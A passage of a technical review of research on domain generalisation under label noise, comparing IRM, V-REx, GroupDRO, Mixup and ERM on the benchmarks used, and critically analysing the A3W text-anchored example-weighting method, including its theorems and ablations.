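Qiao and Low then extended training to 20,000 steps at 25% noise. GroupDRO memorised the wrong labels, as ERM and Mixup did, while IRM and V-REx with strong penalties largely did not. Complete memorisation would have satisfied both penalties, because every domain's risk would have been zero, but training did not reach that point. GroupDRO's early advantage therefore came from slower memorisation, which fits its known need for early stopping.

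The value of this experiment as a test of the theory depends on how Qiao and Low added the noise. In the original ColoredMNIST, colour is assigned from the label after flipping. If Qiao and Low kept that order, shape matches the given label in a fraction 1 − η of the training images and colour matches it in 85%, so colour is the better predictor once the noise exceeds 15%. ERM would then rely on colour even with unlimited data, whereas Theorem 4.2 describes an effect of small samples. A model that used only colour would also match 85% of the wrong labels without memorising any images. ERM's fall to 77.8% at 10% noise, where shape is still the better predictor, is therefore cleaner evidence for the theory than the dramatic results at 25%.

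The original dataset also has flipped labels in the test domain, which would cap accuracy at 1 − η. Every score in the table is below that cap, so IRM's 73.2% may be close to the best possible result.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and online comments

For the real images, Qiao and Low used a standard image network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with data augmentation and early stopping. In the versions they call Waterbirds and CelebA, each of the four groups is a domain. Waterbirds+ and CelebA+ have two domains. Each contains half of every majority group, but one has a third of the minority images and the other has two thirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

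| Method | Waterbirds, η = 0 | η = 10% | η = 25% | Waterbirds+, η = 0 | η = 10% | η = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.7% | 61.4% | 48.8% | 81.5% | 64.6% | 50.4% |
| Mixup | 88.0% | 56.9% | 50.4% | 79.8% | 61.8% | 51.3% |
| GroupDRO | 84.9% | 61.9% | 47.7% | 82.6% | 65.6% | 51.2% |
| IRM | 87.0% | 58.8% | 48.3% | 78.5% | 63.3% | 47.8% |
| V-REx | 87.4% | 59.2% | 46.8% | 78.3% | 66.6% | 51.9% |

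Noise cost every method more than 20 points on Waterbirds at the 10% level, and neither invariance method has a consistent advantage. CelebA+ is no clearer. V-REx led ERM there by 69.9% to 65.4% at 10% noise, but trailed it by 50.0% to 55.0% at 25%. On CelebA, all five methods scored between 59.3% and 63.1% at 10% noise. (The paper's two tables for this dataset credit some of the figures to different methods, so a ranking would mean little.)

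If label noise makes a model rely more on spurious features, it should widen the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. ERM's gap on Waterbirds instead shrank from 5.2 points to 2.2 at 10% noise, while its average accuracy fell from 91.9% to 63.6%. The gap stayed at about 9 points on Waterbirds+ and shrank from 20 points to 11 on CelebA+. Noise hurt all the groups, not mainly the minority. These results don't support the idea that noise increased the models' reliance on spurious features, although selecting models by worst-group accuracy favours small gaps, which may hide part of the effect.

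The fall is also oddly large. At 25% noise, ERM's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 50.3%, no better than guessing, even though three quarters of the labels were still correct.

The Waterbirds version is also a flawed test of label noise and spurious features together. DomainBed's ERM samples the same number of examples from each domain, so when the groups are the domains, the background matches the true class in only half of the examples. This removes the spurious correlation that IRM is supposed to resist, which is probably why ERM's worst-group accuracy without noise was 86.7%, compared with about 60% for ordinary ERM.

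Qiao and Low got similar results on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, with groups based on whether a comment mentions Black people. With the four groups as domains, 10% noise lowered worst-group accuracy from 89.8% to 67.9% for ERM and from 89.2% to 66.9% for IRM. With two mixed domains, IRM was 9 points behind ERM before noise was added and remained behind afterward.

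### Mixup and the domain-shift benchmarks

Mixup blends two training images and trains the model on both labels, in the same proportions:

$$\tilde x=m\,x_i+(1-m)\,x_j,\qquad \text{loss}=m\,\ell(f(\tilde x),\tilde y_i)+(1-m)\,\ell(f(\tilde x),\tilde y_j)$$

for a mixing proportion $m$ between 0 and 1. Because the partner and the proportion keep changing, the model rarely meets the same input twice, which plausibly makes individual images harder to memorise. Blending does nothing, however, to stop a spurious feature from predicting the label.

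Qiao and Low held out each domain in turn on the four domain-shift benchmarks and averaged the results. Mixup did best of the five main methods on these benchmarks.

| Method | PACS, 10% | PACS, 25% | VLCS, 10% | VLCS, 25% | OfficeHome, 10% | OfficeHome, 25% | TerraIncognita, 10% | TerraIncognita, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.0% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 71.9% | 62.2% | 54.9% | 52.1% | 48.5% |
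| Mixup | 83.6% | 75.2% | 75.5% | 71.9% | 63.9% | 57.5% | 53.2% | 51.3% |
| GroupDRO | 82.4% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 71.2% | 61.3% | 54.1% | 51.8% | 50.6% |
| IRM | 80.4% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 70.3% | 61.2% | 53.9% | 48.3% | 44.4% |
| V-REx | 81.4% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 71.8% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 48.3% | 48.9% |

Averaged over the four datasets, Mixup outscored ERM by 1.2 points at 10% noise and 1.5 at 25%. IRM trailed ERM by 1.7 points at 10% and 2.6 at 25%, so it fell further behind as noise increased, when resistance to noise should have helped it. V-REx's score dropped the least between the two noise levels (4.5 points, against 5.4 for ERM), but it was below ERM's at both.

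Mixup's lead is modest and uneven. At 25% noise it beat ERM on all four OfficeHome domains. On TerraIncognita, most of its advantage came from one camera, where it scored 62.2% against ERM's 52.3%. On PACS it did better than ERM on cartoons and photographs but worse on art and sketches, and their worst-domain accuracies were nearly the same (67.8% and 67.9%). IRM's PACS average was lowered mainly by sketches, where it scored 56.4%, 13 points below ERM, although it beat ERM on photographs.

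Qiao and Low also ran CORAL, IB-IRM, Fish and Fishr on three of the datasets. IB-IRM combines IRM with a penalty on surplus information in the features. Fish aligns the gradients of different domains, and Fishr penalises differences in gradient variance between domains. The results at 25% noise follow, in order of accuracy on ColoredMNIST. The Waterbirds+ figures are worst-group accuracy.

| Method | ColoredMNIST | Waterbirds+ | PACS |
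|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 73.2% | 47.8% | 71.0% |
| IB-IRM | 71.3% | 48.6% | 67.8% |
| Fishr | 67.6% | 53.5% | 74.5% |
| V-REx | 57.8% | 51.9% | 73.5% |
| GroupDRO | 48.3% | 51.2% | 74.7% |
| ERM | 39.5% | 50.4% | 74.5% |
| Fish | 37.7% | 49.8% | 77.0% |
| CORAL | 37.2% | 53.5% | 75.9% |
| Mixup | 24.7% | 51.3% | 75.2% |

The methods rank in nearly the reverse order on PACS as on ColoredMNIST (the rank correlation is about −0.85). Many of the differences on PACS are small, so the exact ranking isn't reliable, but success on ColoredMNIST is clearly a poor guide to which method to use on PACS. Fish and CORAL also beat Mixup on PACS, so Mixup's first place depends partly on which methods are compared.

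### Three explanations for the gap

Qiao and Low conclude that robustness to noise does not necessarily improve accuracy on real data. They offer three reasons why ERM remains competitive.

Pretraining and data augmentation may prevent memorisation, since a model that starts with good features needs fewer training steps. As evidence, the researchers cite lower memorisation on Waterbirds than on ColoredMNIST, which they also attribute to early stopping. Their figures show this difference only at the higher noise level, 25%, where ERM memorised 58.4% of the wrong labels on Waterbirds and 74.5% on ColoredMNIST. At 10% noise, it memorised 33.4% on Waterbirds, slightly more than on ColoredMNIST.

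The same figures suggest a simpler explanation, that the penalty mostly failed to resist noise on the real images. On Waterbirds at 25% noise, IRM memorised 54.3% of the wrong labels, twice its share on ColoredMNIST and only 4 points less than ERM. On Waterbirds+ it memorised more than ERM (38.7% against 35.1%). These experiments therefore can't show whether resisting noise would have been useful.

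Pretraining alone does not make IRM redundant, at least on text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) kept a pretrained language encoder fixed and trained only a linear layer on its output, with either ERM or IRMv1. They built pairs of training domains in which a misleading feature varied in strength, such as matching the label 70% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other, and reversed the relationship in the test domain. IRM beat ERM by 7 to 58 points in all nine combinations of dataset and type of spurious correlation, and it continued to avoid relying on the misleading features as label noise rose. On data like the training set, IRM was 2 to 12 points worse than ERM. The experiment shows that IRM can select the right features under label noise, but it provides little evidence about memorisation, because the linear layer had only 768 weights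 per class for at least 70,000 training examples and could not memorise many of them.

Qiao and Low also suggest that the spurious features in CelebA may be no easier to learn than the invariant ones, in which case Theorem 4.2 would not apply. The stable or shrinking gaps between average and worst-group accuracy fit this idea, but it remains a conjecture because nobody measured how hard each feature was to learn. For domain shift, they similarly conjecture that a model might need a more complicated rule to exploit every training domain's own misleading features than to use the invariant ones. More training domains could then help even plain ERM.

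The best-supported explanation is that the domains differ too little for an invariance penalty to work. The strength of the spurious correlation differs by 10 points between ColoredMNIST's training domains. Qiao and Low say the difference is under 2 points for Waterbirds+ and CelebA+, but their group counts imply about 3 points for Waterbirds+ (96.6% and 93.4%) and 0.6 for CelebA+. Since the V-REx penalty grows with the square of the difference, it would be about ten times smaller on Waterbirds+ than on ColoredMNIST for the same reliance on the spurious feature. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a similar contrast in earlier work on language inference by Dranker and colleagues. In that work, IRM helped little when the domains were natural genres of text and did better when the domains were built to differ in a known bias.

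This does not explain the version of Waterbirds with groups as domains, because those domains differ as much as possible. In that version, sampling equally from each group had already countered the spurious correlation, which is what the penalty is meant to do.

### Noise that differs between domains

Qiao and Low used the same noise level in every domain, which is the easier case for an invariance penalty. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, studied noise that differs between domains, but they added it to the input features, not the labels. They took Kamath and colleagues' counterexample, in which shape is a stronger feature than colour, and added random noise with a different mean and variance in each domain. In the limit of an infinitely strong penalty, both IRMv1 and V-REx predicted zero for every input, with a risk of 0.50 against 0.18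 for the best invariant predictor. IRMv1 collapsed only when the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeded 40 million, far beyond practical values, but at much lower weights the noise could still make it rely more on colour.

Their alternative, ICorr, penalises differences between domains in how strongly the model's output correlates with the label. Noise in the inputs that is independent of the label leaves this correlation unchanged for the best invariant predictor, and ICorr found that predictor in their example. But randomly flipping labels at rate η in a two-class problem multiplies the measured correlation by 1 − 2η. If η differs between domains, even a perfect invariant model would violate ICorr's condition.

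### Tuning and model selection

Qiao and Low followed DomainBed in trying 20 random combinations of hyperparameters per method, and concede that this may be too few for some methods. They note that their GroupDRO results on Waterbirds and CelebA were much lower than Sagawa and colleagues' reproducible baseline. A short search probably hurts methods with a penalty strength to tune more than it hurts ERM, so poor hyperparameters may partly explain why IRM scored two or three points below ERM on the domain-shift benchmarks.

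The way they chose the final model, by contrast, favoured IRM. They used a small validation set from the test domain for ColoredMNIST and 20% of the test data for the domain-shift benchmarks. In DomainBed's study, IRM's advantage on ColoredMNIST disappeared without such data, so the 34-point lead over ERM that they report at 25% noise would probably shrink or disappear too. On PACS and the other domain-shift benchmarks, IRM trailed even with this help, which makes the negative result there more convincing than the positive one on ColoredMNIST.

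The study also covered only existing methods, as Wang and colleagues later pointed out. None of the nine was designed to handle wrong labels and a change of domain together.

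## 2025: Weighting examples by similarity to a text description of their class

In March 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed Anchor Alignment and Adaptive Weighting (A3W), a method aimed at wrong labels and unseen domains together. Like the earlier reweighting methods, it gives each training image a weight, but it bases that weight on the class name instead of the loss. A language encoder turns each class name into a fixed vector, the text anchor, and an image gets more weight when its features lie close to the anchor of its given label. A class name contains no mislabelled images or misleading backgrounds, but whether A3W benefits from this depends on how it connects images to the text.

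### Why text

The anchors come from CLIP, whose image and text encoders were trained together to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Earlier work had suggested that the text encoder was the more useful one for domain generalisation. *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Improving Domain Generalization in Image Classification* (2023) argues that CLIP's image encoder is not domain-invariant and credits CLIP's performance on new domains to its text embeddings. *A Sentence Speaks a Thousand Images* (2023) describes training another network to imitate CLIP, and reports slightly higher accuracy with text vectors as the target (89.0%) than with image vectors (88.4%).

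Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, measured how much the vectors from different encoders reveal about an image's domain. Image encoders retained a good deal of this information, while text encoders retained almost none, even from captions that mentioned the picture's style.

An anchor made from a class name is trivially domain-invariant, because A3W uses the same vector for every dog, whether in a photograph or a sketch. A vector of random numbers would be just as invariant, so invariant anchors do not guarantee invariant image features.

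### The training procedure

CLIP's text encoder splits the prompt "a photo of a dog" into tokens, processes them with a transformer and converts the output at the last token into a vector. A3W scales this vector to length 1. The resulting anchor $a_c$ for class $c$ stays fixed throughout training.

A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the same network that Qiao and Low used, turns each image $x$ into features $\Phi(x)$. An ordinary classifier $g$ predicts the class from these features. Each class also has its own trainable linear projection $P_c$, which maps the features into the space of the text vectors.

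For the first 10% of the training steps (500 of 5,000), A3W trains only the ResNet and the classifier, with the usual cross-entropy loss $\ell$ on the given labels. After this warm-up, it computes a similarity for each image in the batch:

$$s_i=\cos\left(P_{\tilde y_i}\Phi(x_i),\,a_{\tilde y_i}\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Only the projection and anchor of the given label $\tilde y_i$ enter the formula, so A3W never checks whether another class would fit the image better. A softmax over the $N$ images in the batch turns the similarities into weights that sum to 1:

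$$w_i=\frac{\exp(\tau s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\tau s_j)}$$

A larger $\tau$ makes these weights less equal, the opposite of its effect in POTER. The weights multiply both parts of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\left[-\lambda s_i+\ell(g(\Phi(x_i)),\tilde y_i)\right]$$

The first part pulls the features towards the anchor, and the second trains the classifier. Dai and colleagues got their best results with $\lambda$ = 0.1. At that setting the alignment term changes an example's loss by at most 0.1 in either direction, whereas a uniform guess among seven classes has a cross-entropy of 1.95. So early in the main phase, the anchors probably affect training more through the weights than through the alignment term. In the paper's diagram, the weights come from a copy of the similarities, probably to keep the gradient from flowing through them. Otherwise, the network could lower its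 loss by shifting weight away from hard examples.

It is unclear how often A3W updates the projections. According to the text and its formula, it does so once every 10% of training, or about ten times in 5,000 steps, and updates the ResNet and classifier in the other steps. The pseudocode has the same schedule but also updates "layers" in the other steps, which would mean the projections train almost continuously.

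For predictions, A3W uses a second network whose parameters $\bar\theta$ are an average of the first network's parameters $\theta$ at many points in training:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\frac{k\,\bar\theta+\theta}{k+1}$$

where $k$ counts the updates so far. Dai and colleagues call this an exponential moving average, which would favour recent values, but the formula weights all the values equally. The text anchors play no part at test time. They influence the final model only through what it learned in training.

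### A batch of four images

Suppose a batch contains four images with similarities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. The last row of the table gives the effective sample size, $n_{\mathrm{eff}}=1/\sum_iw_i^2$, which is 4 when all the weights are equal and 1 when one image has all the weight.

| Similarity | Weight, τ = 5 | Weight, τ = 10 | Weight, τ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.665 | 0.786 |
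| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.245 | 0.175 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.090 | 0.039 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| Effective sample size | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The ratio of two weights is $e^{\tau(s_i-s_j)}$, so only differences in similarity matter. At τ = 10, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the weight by 2.7 and a difference of 0.7 multiplies it by about 1,100. Dai and colleagues prefer continuous weights to a yes-or-no selection because every example then contributes to the gradient. The fourth image still contributes, but with about 0.2% of the weight it would have in an unweighted batch, so in practice A3W discards it.

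When Dai and colleagues varied τ from 5 to 15, accuracy was highest at 10 and fell sharply at 15. They suggest that the weighting had become too selective and was losing useful information. The effective sample size supports this explanation, and in a larger batch the loss can be much greater than in the table. If the similarities follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, then roughly

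$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}\approx N e^{-\tau^2\sigma^2}$$

If $\sigma$ = 0.1, a batch of 96 images (DomainBed's default of 32 from each of three training domains) has an effective sample size of about 75 at τ = 5, 35 at τ = 10 and 10 at τ = 15. Gradients based on so few images are noisy. But Dai and colleagues do not report how widely the similarities varied, so the effective sample sizes in their experiments may differ. A high τ would also do damage if some of the best-aligned images had wrong labels.

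### How much outside knowledge enters

A3W takes only one vector per class from CLIP. It never passes its images through CLIP's image encoder, so it makes no use of what CLIP learned about how dogs look. The network has to learn which images belong near which vector from the training labels, some of which are wrong.

A3W differs greatly from methods whose reference can be compared with images from the start, because its ResNet cannot match images to text before it has trained on the noisy labels. POTER compares training images with verified images in the same feature space. *TANGO*, a 2026 method for fine-tuning vision-language models on noisy labels, uses fixed text anchors as the classifier and checks each given label against them. It can do this because a vision-language model can already match images to text before fine-tuning.

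The anchors do contain some information, namely the angles between them. CLIP may place "dog" nearer to "horse" than to "guitar", for example, and the seven classes of PACS have 21 such angles. If all classes shared one projection, these angles would constrain how the network arranged its features. With a separate projection for each class, they impose no such constraint. Take any other vector of length 1 as the anchor for class $c$, and let $R_c$ be a rotation that turns $a_c$ into it. Rotating the projection in the same way leaves every similarity unchanged:

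$$\cos\left(R_cP_c\Phi(x),\,R_ca_c\right)=\cos\left(P_c\Phi(x),\,a_c\right)$$

Text anchors and random anchors therefore allow the same similarities, weights and losses. The choice can affect the result only through how training proceeds, for instance if it changes the projections' starting values or if the projections get too few updates to adapt. Dai and colleagues say that the anchors initialise the projections, but they do not explain how a vector becomes a matrix, and the pseudocode starts with "empty" layers. In their later manuscript, random anchors performed far worse than text anchors, so a training detail of this kind may matter a great deal.

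Separate projections also allow a more serious failure. The features of a ResNet-50 are averages of non-negative numbers, so their sum is positive for practically any image. Now let

$$P_c=a_c\mathbf{1}^{\top},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad P_c\Phi(x)=\left(\sum_k\Phi_k(x)\right)a_c$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The projection of every image then points exactly along $a_c$, and the similarity is 1 whatever the image shows. If every class has such a projection, all the weights are equal and A3W becomes ERM with weight averaging. This is also the best possible outcome for the alignment term. Nothing in the loss keeps horses away from the "dog" anchor, because the "dog" projection trains only on images with the label "dog".

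Training may well stop short of this extreme, especially if the projections have only ten updates, but a "dog" projection that matched most four-legged animals would still give a horse labelled "dog" a high weight. The projections also have ample capacity to move towards the extreme. With 2,048 image features and text vectors of length 512, a common size for CLIP, each has about a million parameters, so the 65 classes of OfficeHome would need 68 million, more than twice as many as the ResNet.

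Lyou and colleagues avoid this problem by using one encoder for all classes and a loss that contrasts them. For an image of class $k$ with the encoded vector $z$, the main term is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z,a_k)/T)}{\sum_{c}\exp(\cos(z,a_c)/T)}$$

where $T$ is a temperature. An image cannot lower this loss by being close to every anchor at once. Two further terms concentrate the features of each class and align their average with the anchor.

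Their experiments, all without added label noise, show how much the text contributes in such a design. The table gives accuracy with a ResNet-50.

| Source of the anchors | PACS (7 classes) | OfficeHome (65 classes) | DomainNet (345 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 96.9% | 79.0% | 58.3% |
| Random vectors | 95.5% | 76.6% | 36.4% |

The meaning of the class names made little difference with seven classes and a large difference with 345. On OfficeHome, two ordinary language encoders, MiniLM and MPNet, did about as well as CLIP (79.1% and 78.7%), so the benefit there did not depend on the encoder having been trained with images. Much of the gain came from the term that concentrates each class. Adding it to the main loss raised OfficeHome accuracy from 73.4% to 78.9%, and also aligning the class averages raised it to 79.0%. The absolute scores need independent confirmation, because 96.9%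 on PACS is more than seven points above the next-best method with the same network in the paper's comparison. The comparison between anchors is still informative because it holds the rest of the method fixed.

If A3W's anchors supply little knowledge about images, its similarity score mainly reflects how well the network has fitted the given label so far. The score can still help, because the network should learn to align correctly labelled images first, for the same reason that the small-loss rule works, and the low weights on mislabelled images would slow their memorisation. Once the network has memorised the wrong labels, the score would stop being useful, as the loss does. The weighting also reinforces early mistakes, because an image that aligns well gets more weight, and the network then learns to align it even more closely.

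### Unusual images with correct labels

Suppose all four images in the batch are labelled "dog", and the first three are a photograph, a painting and a cartoon of a dog. The fourth, with a similarity of 0.1, could be a mislabelled photograph of a horse or a correctly labelled rough sketch of a dog. A3W gives it a weight of 0.001 either way, because the weight depends only on similarity.

Dai and colleagues treat this as a strength, writing that the weights reduce the influence of examples that are "noisy or out-of-distribution". That would be reasonable if noisy labels were the only problem, but in domain generalisation, unusual examples with correct labels are valuable because they show which features hold across domains. Wang and colleagues found that noisy-label methods often fail to distinguish these examples from mislabelled ones and overfit to the domains that are easiest to learn.

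The softmax can undo the equal sampling of domains. If sketches make up a third of a batch and their similarities are 0.1 lower than those of the other images, they receive only 16% of the total weight at τ = 10. If the gap is 0.2, they receive 6%. Classes that are hard to align also lose weight, because the same softmax covers images of all classes.

In the running example, a network that had learned only the background would align 860 photographs well and 140 badly, including all 45 correctly labelled minority images. The background matches the given label in 86% of the unweighted data. With τ = 10, weighting raises this share to 94% for a similarity gap of 0.1 and to more than 99.9% for a gap of 0.7. A3W would then strengthen the spurious correlation, as the small-loss rule does. It can avoid this only if the similarity depends on the bird, which the anchor does not ensure.

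Text supervision can also carry spurious information. Lyou and colleagues assume in their analysis that it does not, because the anchor depends only on the label and they treat the invariant and spurious parts of an image as independent. That independence assumption excludes data such as Waterbirds. With equally common classes and γ = 0.95, the true label carries 0.71 bits of information about the background, out of a possible 1 bit, and so does an anchor chosen by that label.

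Dai and colleagues suggest that future work use prompts that match the domain, such as "a sketch of a dog". A fixed prompt about photographs seems a poor reference for sketches, but the wording may not matter much with separate trainable projections. Lyou and colleagues tried two kinds of richer class description with their shared encoder, and neither improved on "a photo of a" followed by the class name (77.4% and 79.1% on average over four datasets, against 79.4%). They did not test separate prompts for each domain.

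### The theoretical claims

In Theorem 3.1, Dai and colleagues state that for a large enough τ, the weights concentrate on correctly labelled examples, so that training approximates training on clean data. They argue in the proof that a mislabelled example tends to align worse with its anchor and therefore gets a small weight. But they assume this worse alignment, which is the main thing they need to prove.

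The theorem is false without that assumption. As τ grows, the softmax puts nearly all the weight on the best-aligned image in the batch, whether its label is right or wrong. If the image with a similarity of 0.8 in the batch of four were the mislabelled one, raising τ from 5 to 15 would raise its weight from 0.50 to 0.79.

A weaker statement is easy to prove. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the batch has wrong labels, and every correctly labelled image has a similarity at least $\Delta$ higher than every mislabelled one. The total weight on wrong labels is then at most

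$$\frac{\eta}{\eta+(1-\eta)e^{\tau\Delta}}$$

For 25% noise and τ = 10, this is 11% when $\Delta$ is 0.1 and 1.6% when $\Delta$ is 0.3, so the benefit depends on the size of the gap. Dai and colleagues injected the noise themselves and could have compared the similarities of correct and wrong labels, but they report accuracy instead.

Even if the weights completely separated clean examples from mislabelled ones, the weighted data would not be a representative sample of the clean data. The three well-aligned images in the batch have weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so typical images count for much more than unusual ones. Clean labels also don't remove a spurious correlation. The running example would still have a γ of 0.95 without its wrong labels.

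Lemma 3.1 states that if the gradient of the alignment term never exceeds some bound $\gamma'$, the method excludes models whose features are far from the anchors. This is backwards, because an upper bound on the gradient limits how quickly the loss can rise as features move away. Guaranteeing a substantial penalty would require a lower bound. The gradient of a cosine is also zero when two vectors point in opposite directions, so features as far as possible from their anchor satisfy the condition. Moreover, a penalty raises the loss of such models but does not exclude them, especially when $\lambda$ is as small as 0.1.

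In the later manuscript, submitted to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Dai and colleagues added a bound on the risk in the target domain $Q$, without a proof:

$$\mathcal{R}_Q(h)\le\mathcal{R}_{\hat P_w}(h)+\mathrm{disc}(\hat P_w,Q)+\lambda^\star+E_n$$

Here $h$ is the whole model and $\hat P_w$ is the weighted training sample. The second term is the discrepancy between the features of the weighted sample and those of the target domain. $\lambda^\star$ is the lowest combined risk a single model can achieve on the clean source data and the target. $E_n$ is a sampling error that depends on $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$.

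The usual bound of this kind uses the same source distribution in every term. This one uses the weighted noisy sample for the first two terms and the clean source for $\lambda^\star$, so no term accounts for wrong labels that remain after weighting. Suppose the training and target images look alike and all have equal weights, but every husky in the training set is labelled "cat". A model that learns this rule has almost no training loss. The discrepancy is close to zero because it compares only features, and $\lambda^\star$ is close to zero because a good model for the clean data exists. With enough data, the bound on target risk would be low even though the model gets every husky in the target domain wrong. Defining $\lambda^\star$ on the weighted sample would fix the bound, but $\lambda^\star$ would then be small only if the weighting had removed most of the wrong labels.

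The sampling error is a real drawback. Such errors typically shrink with the square root of the sample size, so in the batch of four, raising τ from 5 to 15 would increase the error by about a third. But standard results assume that the weights do not depend on the model being trained, and A3W's weights depend on it.

According to the first of two corollaries, the discrepancy is at most $L_fL_g$ times a distance between the two sets of features, where $L_f$ measures how strongly the features respond to the input and $L_g$ measures how strongly the classifier responds to the features. Since the distance is already between features, $L_f$ does not belong in the formula, and the inequality can fail when $L_f$ is below 1. Dai and colleagues cite Lemma 3.1 for the claim that alignment reduces $L_f$, but the lemma does not address that claim. Lyou and colleagues provide some separate evidence for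 smoother features. They found that networks trained with text guidance responded less sharply to small changes in images from an unseen domain than networks trained with guidance from CLIP's image encoder, but they did not make the same comparison with a network trained without guidance.

The second corollary uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P_w)$, a measure of how poorly the weighted sample accounts for the target domain. This divergence is infinite whenever the target domain contains an image not in the training set, which is always the case in domain generalisation, so the bound is true but gives no information.

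Dai and colleagues conclude from these results that A3W should reduce the discrepancy between training and unseen domains, and say their experiments confirm this. They report accuracies and two-dimensional plots of the features, but no measurement of the discrepancy.

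## 2025 and 2026: What the results for text-guided weighting show

A3W scored higher than every method Dai and colleagues compared it with, on all five datasets and at both noise levels. They attribute the gain to the text anchors and the weights, but most of it remained when they removed either one.

### The reported gains

Dai and colleagues added symmetric noise at 10% and 25% and followed DomainBed's procedure, with three trials for each held-out domain. They used reduced versions of DomainNet and SVIRO to save computing time. SVIRO replaced TerraIncognita because the subset that Qiao and Low had used was no longer public. The baseline scores on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome come from Qiao and Low's study, except those for URM, which Dai and colleagues added in their later manuscript. URM is a method that encourages evenly distributed features.

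| Dataset | ERM, 10% | Best baseline, 10% | A3W, 10% | ERM, 25% | Best baseline, 25% | A3W, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 82.0% | 83.6% (Mixup) | 85.2% | 74.5% | 75.2% (Mixup) | 82.1% |
| VLCS | 75.0% | 75.5% (Mixup) | 78.5% | 71.9% | 71.9% (ERM, Mixup) | 76.1% |
| OfficeHome | 62.2% | 63.9% (Mixup) | 68.2% | 54.9% | 58.1% (URM) | 65.2% |
| SVIRO | 80.8% | 84.1% (Mixup) | 94.8% | 77.9% | 83.6% (URM) | 93.9% |
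| DomainNet, 15 classes | 70.8% | 71.9% (GroupDRO, URM) | 76.1% | 65.0% | 68.4% (GroupDRO) | 73.9% |

A3W outperformed ERM by an average of 6.4 points at 10% label noise and 9.4 points at 25%. The reported uncertainty of A3W's scores is at most 0.5 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. When noise rose from 10% to 25%, A3W's accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points across the five datasets and ERM's by 5.3. On PACS, A3W's fell by 3.1 points and ERM's by 7.5.

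Dai and colleagues did not report A3W's accuracy with clean labels, so it is unclear how much of its lead over ERM comes from resistance to label noise. Extending a straight line through the two noise levels gives a rough estimate. On PACS, the lead grows from 3.2 to 7.6 points as noise increases, which would put it near zero with clean labels. On SVIRO, it grows only from 14.0 to 16.0 points, which would leave a lead of almost 13 points with clean labels. Two points are a weak basis for a line, but the gain on PACS appears to come from resistance to noise, while most of the gain on SVIRO does not.

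### Removing one part at a time

In the ablation, Dai and colleagues ran A3W without the alignment to text anchors and, separately, with equal weights for all examples. They don't state the noise level, but the full method's scores on four datasets match its main results at 25% noise. The ERM column below comes from the main results at that level.

| Dataset | ERM | A3W without anchors | A3W without weighting | Full A3W |
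|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 74.5% | 80.7% | 79.7% | 82.1% |
| VLCS | 71.9% | 75.5% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| OfficeHome | 54.9% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 65.2% |
| SVIRO | 77.9% | 91.7% | 93.6% | 93.9% |

On OfficeHome, the full method beat ERM by 10.3 points, compared with 10.2 without anchors and 9.8 without weighting. Without anchors, the method kept 82% of its gain over ERM on PACS and 86% on both VLCS and SVIRO. Without weighting, it kept 68% on PACS, 55% on VLCS and 98% on SVIRO. The weights therefore seem to matter on PACS and VLCS, and the anchors add little anywhere.

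No run removed both parts at once. If their effects add up, a version with neither would keep 3.8 of the 7.6 points gained on PACS, 1.7 of 4.2 on VLCS, 9.7 of 10.3 on OfficeHome and 13.5 of 16.0 on SVIRO. It could keep less if each part partly makes up for the loss of the other.

It is also unclear what the version "without anchors" did, since A3W normally needs the anchors to compute its example weights. If this version weighted all examples equally, it was ordinary training with weight averaging, which alone beat ERM by 6.2 points on PACS. If it dropped only the alignment term from the loss and kept the example weights, the projections were probably not trained, since those weights appear to use a copy of the similarities that passes back no gradient.

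The DomainNet figures cannot be used in the same way, because the full method scores 73.9% in the main results but 86.5% in the ablation. A mix-up between the two noise levels does not explain the difference, since the method scores only 76.1% at 10% noise. Within the ablation, removing the anchors lowered the score by 1.0 points and removing the weighting lowered it by 0.7.

### What else differs from the baselines

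The remaining gain most likely comes from weight averaging, which A3W uses but the standard versions of ERM, Mixup and the other baselines do not. SWAD, a 2021 method, and ERM++ also average weights, but without using any text.

Averaging parameters over training could plausibly limit the harm from wrong labels, because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. A3W's average counts every saved set of parameters equally, so half of it comes from the first half of training. If a linear model learned the general pattern almost at once and its memorised part then grew at a constant rate, the averaged model would contain nearly the whole pattern but only half of the final memorisation.

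Dai and colleagues write that the averaged network "contributes incremental stability but is not solely responsible for the performance gains", but they give no figures for this. ERM with the same averaging would have been an easy control to run, and without it readers cannot tell how much of A3W's lead comes from its new components.

Differences in code and tuning may also contribute to A3W's lead, since some of the baseline scores come from another team. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the lead is also large on SVIRO, where Dai and colleagues ran the baselines themselves. Every method's settings were tuned using 20% of the test-domain data, which could help A3W more than ERM because A3W has more settings to tune.

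Changing the strength of the alignment term or how often the projections were updated made little difference to the method's accuracy, as one would expect if the alignment adds little. The learning rate mattered much more. Accuracy was best at $10^{-4}$ and fell considerably at higher rates, while ERM and Mixup stayed fairly stable until about $10^{-3}$.

### The missing comparisons

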